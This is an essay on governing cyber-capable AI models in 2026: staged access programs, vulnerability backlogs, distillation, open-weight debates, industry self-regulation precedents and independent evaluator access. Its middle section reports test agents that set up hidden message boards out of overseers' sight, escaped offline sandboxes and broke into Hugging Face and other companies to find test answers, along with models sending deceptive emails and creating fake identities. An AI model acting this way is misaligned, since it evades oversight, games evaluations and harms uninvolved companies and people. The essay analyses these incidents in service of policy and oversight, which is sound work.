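Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network or security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for running it.

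In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to Techzine, citing the Financial Times. Access kept widening, apart from an interruption that the US government ordered that month. By October even the lowest tier of the verification program included Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model that only a few dozen organizations could use in April.

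OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February. In April the company said it was expanding the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Ordinary members use existing models, which refuse fewer of their security requests. Members in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is trained to help with more sensitive work, such as looking for flaws in a finished program without its source code. OpenAI says the rules still prohibit making or deploying malware, stealing data and testing systems without permission.

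Both companies gave earlier access to organizations they already knew or could easily check. At Anthropic, an independent researcher needs a paid plan and can apply only for Defense Access, so penetration testers who work alone can't get the tier meant for penetration testing. A security firm can apply to use the model on its customers' systems, but it can't yet sell a scanner built on the model. Whatever their purpose, these restrictions may protect large security companies from smaller competitors.

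Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants who mainly serve armies, spy agencies or police, and it considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over access. An honest security company can fail this second test because of where it is based. Microsoft had a similar worry when it cut back its early warnings to Chinese firms.

### What defenders found and fixed

Mythos Preview found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

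Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software after a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, not counting 5,500 from its own scans of open-source projects. It expected the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey. The survey total is hard for outsiders to check.

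By May, the model's scans of open-source software had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent were serious. If the rest followed the same pattern, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious.

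Repairs went much more slowly. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. It was still early, since the usual deadline before publication is 90 days, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and volunteers do much of the work. By contrast, companies that used Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

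The backlog grew in the autumn. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the findings in Anthropic's public ledger rose from 26,153 to 37,966 between September 8 and November 2, while those marked as fixed rose from 202 to 217. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, called the numbers damning.

The ledger's figures are less damning than they look. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed the ledger's total, so the ledger clearly omits some of the fixes made by the program's partners. Garrity himself counted 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that he could credit to Anthropic. The ledger also includes thousands of unconfirmed findings, and Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches. Still, it shows no sign that open-source repairs are catching up.

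Garrity also reported that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Anthropic claims that 94.2 percent of its checked findings are real, but the new service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so the two rates need not match. Volunteer maintainers still have to spend time on the reports they reject.

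Attackers are known to have exploited only two of Garrity's 442 vulnerabilities. The flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them first. Most known flaws never lead to an attack, so we can't tell from this figure which explanation is right.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in October, when it launched a program to support infrastructure operators and open-source projects. "We haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", Anthropic (2026) wrote. In April it had promised up to $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in donations to open-source organizations. It later set up a $35 million fund, also in credits, for work that includes repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits pay for computing, but somebody has to review AI-written repairs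 because they can introduce new flaws. Projects that lack reviewers also need money for staff.

### Models that attacked real companies during tests

Staged access is meant to keep a dangerous model away from the wrong customers, but the most serious known incident of 2026 didn't involve a customer.

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The main model involved was for internal research only. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents that were supposed to work alone and offline had begun misusing an internal software service in May. They used it to leave one another messages and found a way to reach the internet through it.

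A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled an outage in early July didn't know about the message board. Their staff closed the security holes they had found, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By July 8 the agents had set up another message board and were online again.

The agents then looked for answers to the test. Between July 10 and 12, they broke into Hugging Face using login credentials that people had accidentally exposed and flaws that its staff didn't know about. They ran commands on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents already had the answer, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check that, so the break-in couldn't improve their scores.

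Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI's security alarm went off on July 19, after the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. Staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, eleven days after the agents got back online.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents had used the unauthorized channel between July 7 and July 13, according to Greenblatt's post about the report (2026). OpenAI had asked the researchers to examine only those seven days (Fortune, 2026). That period excluded the weeks when, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026),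 OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 put a malicious package on a public software site. Anthropic considered the behavior misaligned because the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real. It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions.

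Meta's case came to light in early August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes how a testing contractor, Irregular, accidentally left Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 connected to the internet. The model broke into another company's systems and altered them. Irregular compared its error to the one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

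The UK government's AI Security Institute also had trouble, counting 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, but it hadn't expected them to act outside the test. Having a public body run the tests wouldn't by itself have prevented such accidents.

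The companies took less care with their own experiments than with their customers' requests. According to the table of contents of OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails the company uses for its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. In the companies' defense, someone has to test these models with few safeguards, because testing a model that refuses to attack would reveal little about what a criminal could make it do. The companies also published accounts of what went wrong, including details that embarrassed them.

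Better models may help. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less prone to break out of its test environment in controlled tests. However, several of the summer's incidents happened because people had set up the test wrongly, so relying on the model's good behavior would be unwise. A coalition could require members to confirm that a test system is offline before each run, keep the alarms on even when other safeguards are off, and tell one another promptly about near misses.

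### How much time withholding buys

Even a careful custodian can delay attackers only until they can get a similar model elsewhere. Open-weight models are the biggest concern because users can run them without anyone filtering or recording their requests.

No reliable public figure shows how many months open-weight models trail restricted ones in cyber ability. The ExploitGym results show that two models were far ahead of most of the others tested in May, but not how long the others would need to catch up. Two companies that sell restricted models have made forecasts. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI wrote in August that other companies' models, including open-source ones, would "soon" match the abilities seen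 in the Hugging Face attack.

The value of a lead depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in popular software, and defenders get access to it immediately. Repairs then remove a constant share of the remaining flaws in each period, just as rediscovery shrinks a secret stock of zero-days. The table shows how many flaws would remain when an equally capable open-weight model came out.

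| Lead over open-weight models | Makers repair 5% of remaining flaws a month | Makers repair 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 857 | 512 |
| 6 months | 735 | 262 |
| 12 months | 540 | 69 |

If repairs proceed at 5 percent a month, extending the lead from 6 months to 12 would close another 195 flaws. Raising the repair rate to 20 percent would close another 473 within the original six months. A coalition whose members are short of reviewers should therefore probably fund faster repairs before stricter secrecy.

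The table overstates the benefit, because owners need time to install each repair. If installation takes two months, a six-month lead leaves four months to make repairs that will protect people in time. An attacker may also need only one of the remaining 69 flaws, if it is in the right product.

Each stronger model starts another period in which defenders have to repair flaws before attackers get similar help. Mythos 5.2, for example, is better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities, so it will presumably expose some that earlier models missed. These periods may overlap, in which case maintainers will receive new reports before they have finished with the previous ones.

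### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors can narrow the lead by distillation. A developer sends many requests to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's parameters. Distillation is a common technique and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

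On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. The accusation matters for access control because several of these companies publish open-weight models. Reuters reported in November that one American official described distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers saw it as one reason among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a normal method.

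Staged access gives partial protection against competitors copying a model's cyber skills, because they can't train on exploits that the public model refuses to write. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning. A competitor could copy much of that strength by training its own model on answers to harmless programming questions, and then train it on exploits from other sources.

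Such copying is hard to spot because a developer can spread its questions across many accounts. One account that asked a million questions might attract attention, but 10,000 accounts asking 100 each could look like ordinary customers. AI companies could find more of these networks by comparing payment details and timing with each other, although that would raise the same privacy and competition law problems as other exchanges about customers.

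### The dispute over open models

The companies most likely to join a coalition don't agree that keeping models closed makes people safer. The Open Secure AI Alliance, formed in response to the Hugging Face attack, calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its members argue that defenders need tools they can inspect, modify and run on their own systems, and that broad restrictions would give a few closed AI companies too much influence.

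Hugging Face's own experience is their best evidence. According to Nvidia, Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate the break-in with leading American commercial models, but the safety filters blocked the work. Jowhar's *Tech giants form AI security coalition following a major cyberattack* (2026) reports that they then turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards, so the filters hindered only the victim. Willison considered the incident the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure.

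A better access program might have prevented this failure. If Hugging Face had already been an approved customer with permission for incident response, the filters might not have blocked its staff. But organizations often don't expect to be attacked, and seven business days is a long time to wait for approval when the intruders need only two or three. A coalition would need an emergency desk that could verify a victim within about an hour. Even then, some victims wouldn't want to send stolen files or private code to an outside company.

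The case against releasing model weights openly is that a release can't be undone. A company can ban criminals it finds using its hosted model, but it can't recall a model they have downloaded. Users can also retrain an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses requests. Anthropic argues that if a company released a model like Mythos Preview without proper safeguards, attacks would soon become much cheaper and easier for almost anyone.

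Both arguments can be true, because an open model helps attackers whom a filter would block, and also defenders whom it would block by mistake. The balance depends partly on timing. Releasing a model openly before defenders have fixed their software helps attackers find flaws they can still exploit, while the same release a year later might mostly help organizations that can't get trusted access.

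Both sides have financial reasons for their positions. OpenAI and Anthropic earn more if customers can't get similar abilities free, and critics of restrictions accuse them of seeking protection from competition. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model. Yet Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike joined both the alliance and Project Glasswing, so some companies evidently see a use for both approaches.

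As a possible compromise, coalition members could test an open-weight model before release and, if it scored high enough, give defenders several months with it first. The software industry has a similar practice of usually waiting 90 days before publishing a vulnerability, so that the software's maker can fix it. Each company would have to choose its own delay, since a joint promise to hold back products could lead to an antitrust lawsuit like the one consumers filed in September. Companies outside the coalition could ignore the practice, and Nolan reports that the US government's voluntary review of new models appears to exclude open-weight ones.

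### What companies can do without an outside verifier

Ansari's feasibility study *Beyond Training* (September 2026) assesses ways to control AI models while they are in use. It rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, using evidence from four vendors. Fifteen of the mechanisms rely on technology that at least one major provider already has in production.

However, the rating measures only whether the basic technology is available. Ansari found that the mechanisms are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium ability. None is adequate against a capable, state-backed organization that runs the model itself. The ratings also involve some judgment. When a second person reassessed seven of the mechanisms, five ratings matched and two differed by one point.

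A willing coalition member can check customers, filter their requests, keep records and close accounts without help from the others. Checking customers is harder for a company that hosts a model than for one that rents out computers for training, because training usually involves a few large customers with long jobs. A hosted model may receive a huge number of small requests, many from other programs, and an attacker can divide the work among many accounts.

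A willing member can also keep some control when customers retrain its model. Ansari concludes that retraining removes restrictions built into the model but can leave controls outside it, such as the member's filters, in place. This is a reason to let customers retrain a model on the member's servers rather than give them a copy.

A member can't prove to others on its own that it is applying the controls. Ansari considers the possibility that a company lies about which model it is running or defeats the technical checks meant to confirm it. For example, a dishonest member could show inspectors a heavily filtered model and sell a less restricted one to a favored customer. Even an honest member may leave a control switched off, as OpenAI did in its July tests. Anthropic published how many attack tasks its filters blocked in two of its tiers, but other companies have to take those figures on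 trust unless an outsider can repeat the test on the model that customers use.

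## Holding members to the agreement

Outside checks matter because even a company that could apply every control has a reason to skip some. It earns revenue by selling a restricted model to a customer who failed the identity check. If that customer then attacks a hospital, patients suffer most of the harm, and people may stop trusting every AI company, including those that turned the customer away. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the same problem with pollution, where failed self-regulation often harms a whole industry.

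Lenox expects this to cause several problems. Badly behaved companies may join a program to look respectable, which economists call adverse selection. Members may make less effort after joining because outsiders can't see what they do, which is moral hazard. Others may free-ride, enjoying the industry's better reputation while their competitors do the work. Companies that never join can free-ride in the same way, and Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, points out that they can also benefit from an association's lobbying.

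### When obeying pays

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the penalty it expects is at least as large as its gain from cheating. If g is the gain, p the chance of detection and F the penalty, the condition is

p × F ≥ g, or F ≥ g / p.

If a sale is worth $50 million and has a 25 percent chance of being detected, the penalty must be at least $200 million to deter it. A fine equal to the gain would be far too small, because a company that made four such sales would earn $200 million, pay an average of $50 million in fines, and keep $150 million.

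| Chance of detection | Penalty needed for a sale worth $50 million | Penalty needed for a lead worth $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 25% | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 50% | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 100% | $50 million | $500 million |

Lost customers, higher insurance premiums and the resignation of disgusted employees count as penalties, just as fines do, if the company expects them. Many managers would also refuse to arm a criminal however much they were offered, so the condition matters mainly for the least scrupulous member.

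Audits raise the chance of detection, but a random sample can easily miss a single violation. If an auditor checks a random 5 percent of a member's customer files, a member that has made 20 improper sales has a 64 percent chance of being caught (1 − 0.95²⁰), while a member that has made only one has a 5 percent chance. A single very profitable sale would therefore be the most tempting way to cheat, so the auditor should check all of the largest contracts and sample the rest.

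### Repeated dealings and races

Members of a coalition deal with each other for years, so they can punish cheating without fines. For example, two AI companies might each decide every year whether to let defenders use a new model for a few months before releasing it to everyone. The table shows made-up yearly profits for each company, in millions of dollars.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
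| A waits | A 100, B 100 | A 20, B 160 |
| A releases early | A 160, B 20 | A 60, B 60 |

If they face this choice only once, each does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. They end up with 60 each, although both could have had 100 if neither had released early.

The result can change if they expect to meet again. Suppose each company waits as long as the other does, and releases early forever after the other cheats. Cheating then brings an extra 60 in the first year but costs 40 in every later year. If a dollar of next year's profit is worth δ dollars today, waiting pays when

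40 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 60,

which means δ must be at least 0.6. A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents would wait.

A race makes cheating more attractive. If the first company to release a model wins customers who bring in 300 that year instead of 160, δ has to be at least 0.83 for waiting to be worthwhile. The company with a δ of 0.9 would still wait if it expected the arrangement to last. But if it thought there was a one in four chance each year that one company would get far enough ahead to end cooperation, its effective δ would fall to 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, and it would release early.

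The calculation also assumes that each company immediately sees what the other has done, but a company that secretly sells to a forbidden customer may collect the extra profit for years. The threat is also a bad fit for a safety agreement, because carrying it out puts two dangerous models on the market instead of one. A coalition would do better with penalties that hurt only the company that cheats.

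### The chemical industry's program without penalties

The best-studied example of self-governance without penalties is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

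Every member of the association had to adopt the program, which had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to follow these practices but set no targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The program did not require anyone from outside to check the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but it expelled none in the 1990s. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

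In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in the program in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

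King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction. They counted a firm as improving if its facilities' emissions fell relative to those of similar facilities.

Members initially polluted more than predicted. They were also larger and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known firms were by asking business students which names they recognized. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members in a comparison that allowed for size, visibility and similar differences. A second comparison, which followed each firm over time to remove lasting differences between firms, showed no significant effect of membership. But this method relied on the few firms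 that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the program hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. A trade association looking only at its members' totals could still have declared the program a success. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and that their models explained only a little of the variation between firms.

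The codes covered more than pollution. In 2013 the economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran reported that members' plants had fewer accidents than similar plants, but that members polluted more. A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion in its factory, while its pollution mostly affects the neighbors. Selling a model to the wrong customer is more like pollution, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

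The program did change. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security program with "third-party verification". King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with helping bring about improvements. King and Lenox could do that research only because the law forced factories to publish their emissions, but no law makes AI companies publish how many attackers passed their identity checks.

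### Nuclear operators and gene-synthesis companies

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies inspects and rates each plant. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but the chief executives learn each other's ratings, so a poor rating embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers.

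The operators also jointly own an insurance company, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up this pressure with its power to close a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a member, and that one of those cases ended with a shutdown order.

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that embarrassment alone wasn't enough. INPO criticized the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following year INPO sent the owner a scathing report, and the company's top executives left.

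The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard study of INPO, considered it highly successful. Its effect is hard to measure, because every operator belongs and the government tightened its own rules over the same period. Nuclear operators also had less reason to cheat than AI companies, which compete for the same customers. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in their own regions at regulated prices, so a company that skimped on safety took no customers from the others.

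Gene-synthesis companies are closer to AI companies in this respect. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check the sequence and the customer before filling an order. Members say they account for about 80 percent of the market. A company that stays out saves the cost of screening and can sell to customers whom members refuse.

In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Most of those suppliers were probably not cheating, since an honest company can have a screening program that is easy to fool. But outsiders can't tell such a company from a cheating one without placing a test order. In 2024 the US government decided that researchers with federal grants should buy only from suppliers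 that screen, which would have given suppliers a commercial reason to screen. The Trump administration ordered a revision of that policy in 2025.

### The features that made a difference

King lists what the more effective programs have in common. An outside force, such as campaigners or the threat of regulation, disciplines the members. An impartial party judges whether they comply, and the program has a forum for changing its rules. The table compares the three programs with the White House accord on AI safety.

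| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Gene-synthesis consortium | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | The members themselves | Teams with staff from other plants | The members themselves | Outside evaluators or auditors that the companies hire |
| Cost of failing | Possible expulsion, which never happened | Higher premiums, embarrassment, a report to the regulator | Exclusion at most | None announced |
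| Government's role | Published emissions data, but didn't enforce the codes | Can close a plant | Guidance, later a condition on research grants | Sets deadlines |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong |

Three older programs are too few to tell which feature mattered most, and INPO had nearly all the features at once. King and Lenox suspect that the decisive feature is having "informed outsiders" administer the penalties. Using outsiders keeps a member from turning the process against a rival, and they must know enough to recognize a violation.

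### Penalties a coalition could use

A coalition has a legal problem with penalties that INPO's regulator doesn't have. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far an industry can punish companies for breaking a collective agreement. The Fashion Originators' Guild fined its members, and the Supreme Court cited those fines in ruling against it. Fining a member for hosting a rival's tool would look much the same. Penalizing a member for skipping the identity checks on its own model, or for lying to an auditor, should be easier to defend.

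The simplest penalty would be the loss of a deposit. Each member could place money with an independent trustee and lose it if an outside panel found a serious violation. In the earlier example, the deposit would have to be $200 million to meet the condition. Microsoft could easily afford that, but a small security firm couldn't, so the amount would have to depend on revenue. That seems fair, since the gain from cheating probably also grows with a company's size.

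Expulsion is a weaker penalty than it sounds, because it frees the company to make the forbidden sale openly. It deters a company only if membership provides something valuable that the company can't get elsewhere. Early warnings of unrepaired flaws might be valuable enough to a security firm, but they would matter less to a company like Google, which has its own researchers. Cutting off any member's warnings would also leave its customers less protected. Browser makers had a much better penalty for careless certificate authorities, which was to stop trusting their certificates.

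Insurers could penalize careless companies without any agreement among competitors. If an insurer charged an AI company more for failing an audit, as the nuclear insurer does for a poor rating, carelessness would cost the company money before anyone was hurt. But the insurer would have to bear enough of the damage to have a reason to charge more, and courts have not yet settled who is liable when a model helps someone attack a hospital.

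Public promises can also become legally enforceable. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a member that advertised identity checks but didn't carry them out would run some risk. The current administration may not be eager to use this power. Duball noticed that President Trump left out the FTC when he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI.

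### What evaluators may see and publish

AI companies have made more progress on detection than on penalties. In early December, Trump's AI task force gave the accord's six signatories a deadline to hire an outside auditor, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. Two of the six had already given evaluators access.

Anthropic went further in October, when it gave the nonprofit METR what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some evidence about safety would help attackers or competitors. An evaluator can study that evidence and tell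 the public what it concludes.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them. The categories include customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

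OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work is narrower.

| Assessor and company | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with employee-like access | Its own reports; Anthropic can redact within fixed categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
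| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | A report on released models only; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Some lessons; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

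Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

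The most troubling term bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which include the main model in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found signs of a similar problem in such a model, the public wouldn't learn of it from the report. But the full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on it.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal. One limit is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). This protects OpenAI from office gossip, but employees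 are often the first to know that something is wrong. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack and that executives ignored them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

Mowshowitz likes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September 12 promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

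A coalition on cyber weapons would most need to know whether members refuse the customers they have promised to refuse, and none of these assessments tests that. To find out, auditors would have to apply for access under false identities, as the MIT researchers did with DNA suppliers, and rerun each member's tests on the model that customers actually use. Such tests cost little and don't require access to a company's training secrets, so members would have less excuse for redacting the results.

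The auditors also need checking, because a company that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman audits technology companies, asks who will audit the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Another auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that without rules, careless firms will undercut those that do the work properly. Both would profit from rules that favor established auditors, but the problem they describe is real. A coalition could avoid it by having the trustee choose each member's auditor and pay them from a common fund.

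### Whether voluntary audits constrain companies or delay laws

The case for voluntary audits rests mainly on METR's record at Anthropic. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but said the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the report in response.

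A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. These reviews show that an evaluator can publicly contradict the company it reviews and still keep its access, at least so far.

Deeper access has not made it easier for readers to check METR's reasoning. In March, METR (2026) described five redactions in another review and thought publishing the missing passages would add little. By November, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep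 confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of what it had to leave out, but readers had to trust METR on much of the rest.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, for several reasons. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. Gyges thinks Anthropic's comparison of METR to a bank examiner is so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

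The tone is harsh, and Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published the terms. Social ties haven't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic's evidence. But the terms don't answer the last objection, since a bank can't ask its examiner to leave. METR used to be modest about its role, saying in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to be auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

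More worryingly, the audits could persuade politicians that no law is necessary. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. The history of Responsible Care partly supports him. King and Lenox warn that a trade association whose members are worried about their reputation can try to improve public opinion instead of fixing the problem, and that the worst members can use their membership as a "smoke screen".

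It isn't clear, however, that the accord has displaced any law, since Congress was already at an impasse before the companies signed. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the voluntary approach a step forward in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Voluntary audits also give people experience and produce methods that a future regulator would need. An agency created in 2027 would probably hire from METR, Apollo and Transluce.

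The audits raise the probability of detection, p, but barely change the penalty, F. If evaluators increased the chance of detecting a violation worth $50 million from 25 to 80 percent, the penalty needed to deter it would fall from $200 million to $62.5 million. But a member that faces no penalty risks only bad publicity if it is caught, and the effect of that is hard to estimate. OpenAI didn't visibly lose customers after the Hugging Face attack, although it does face a class action over the incident.

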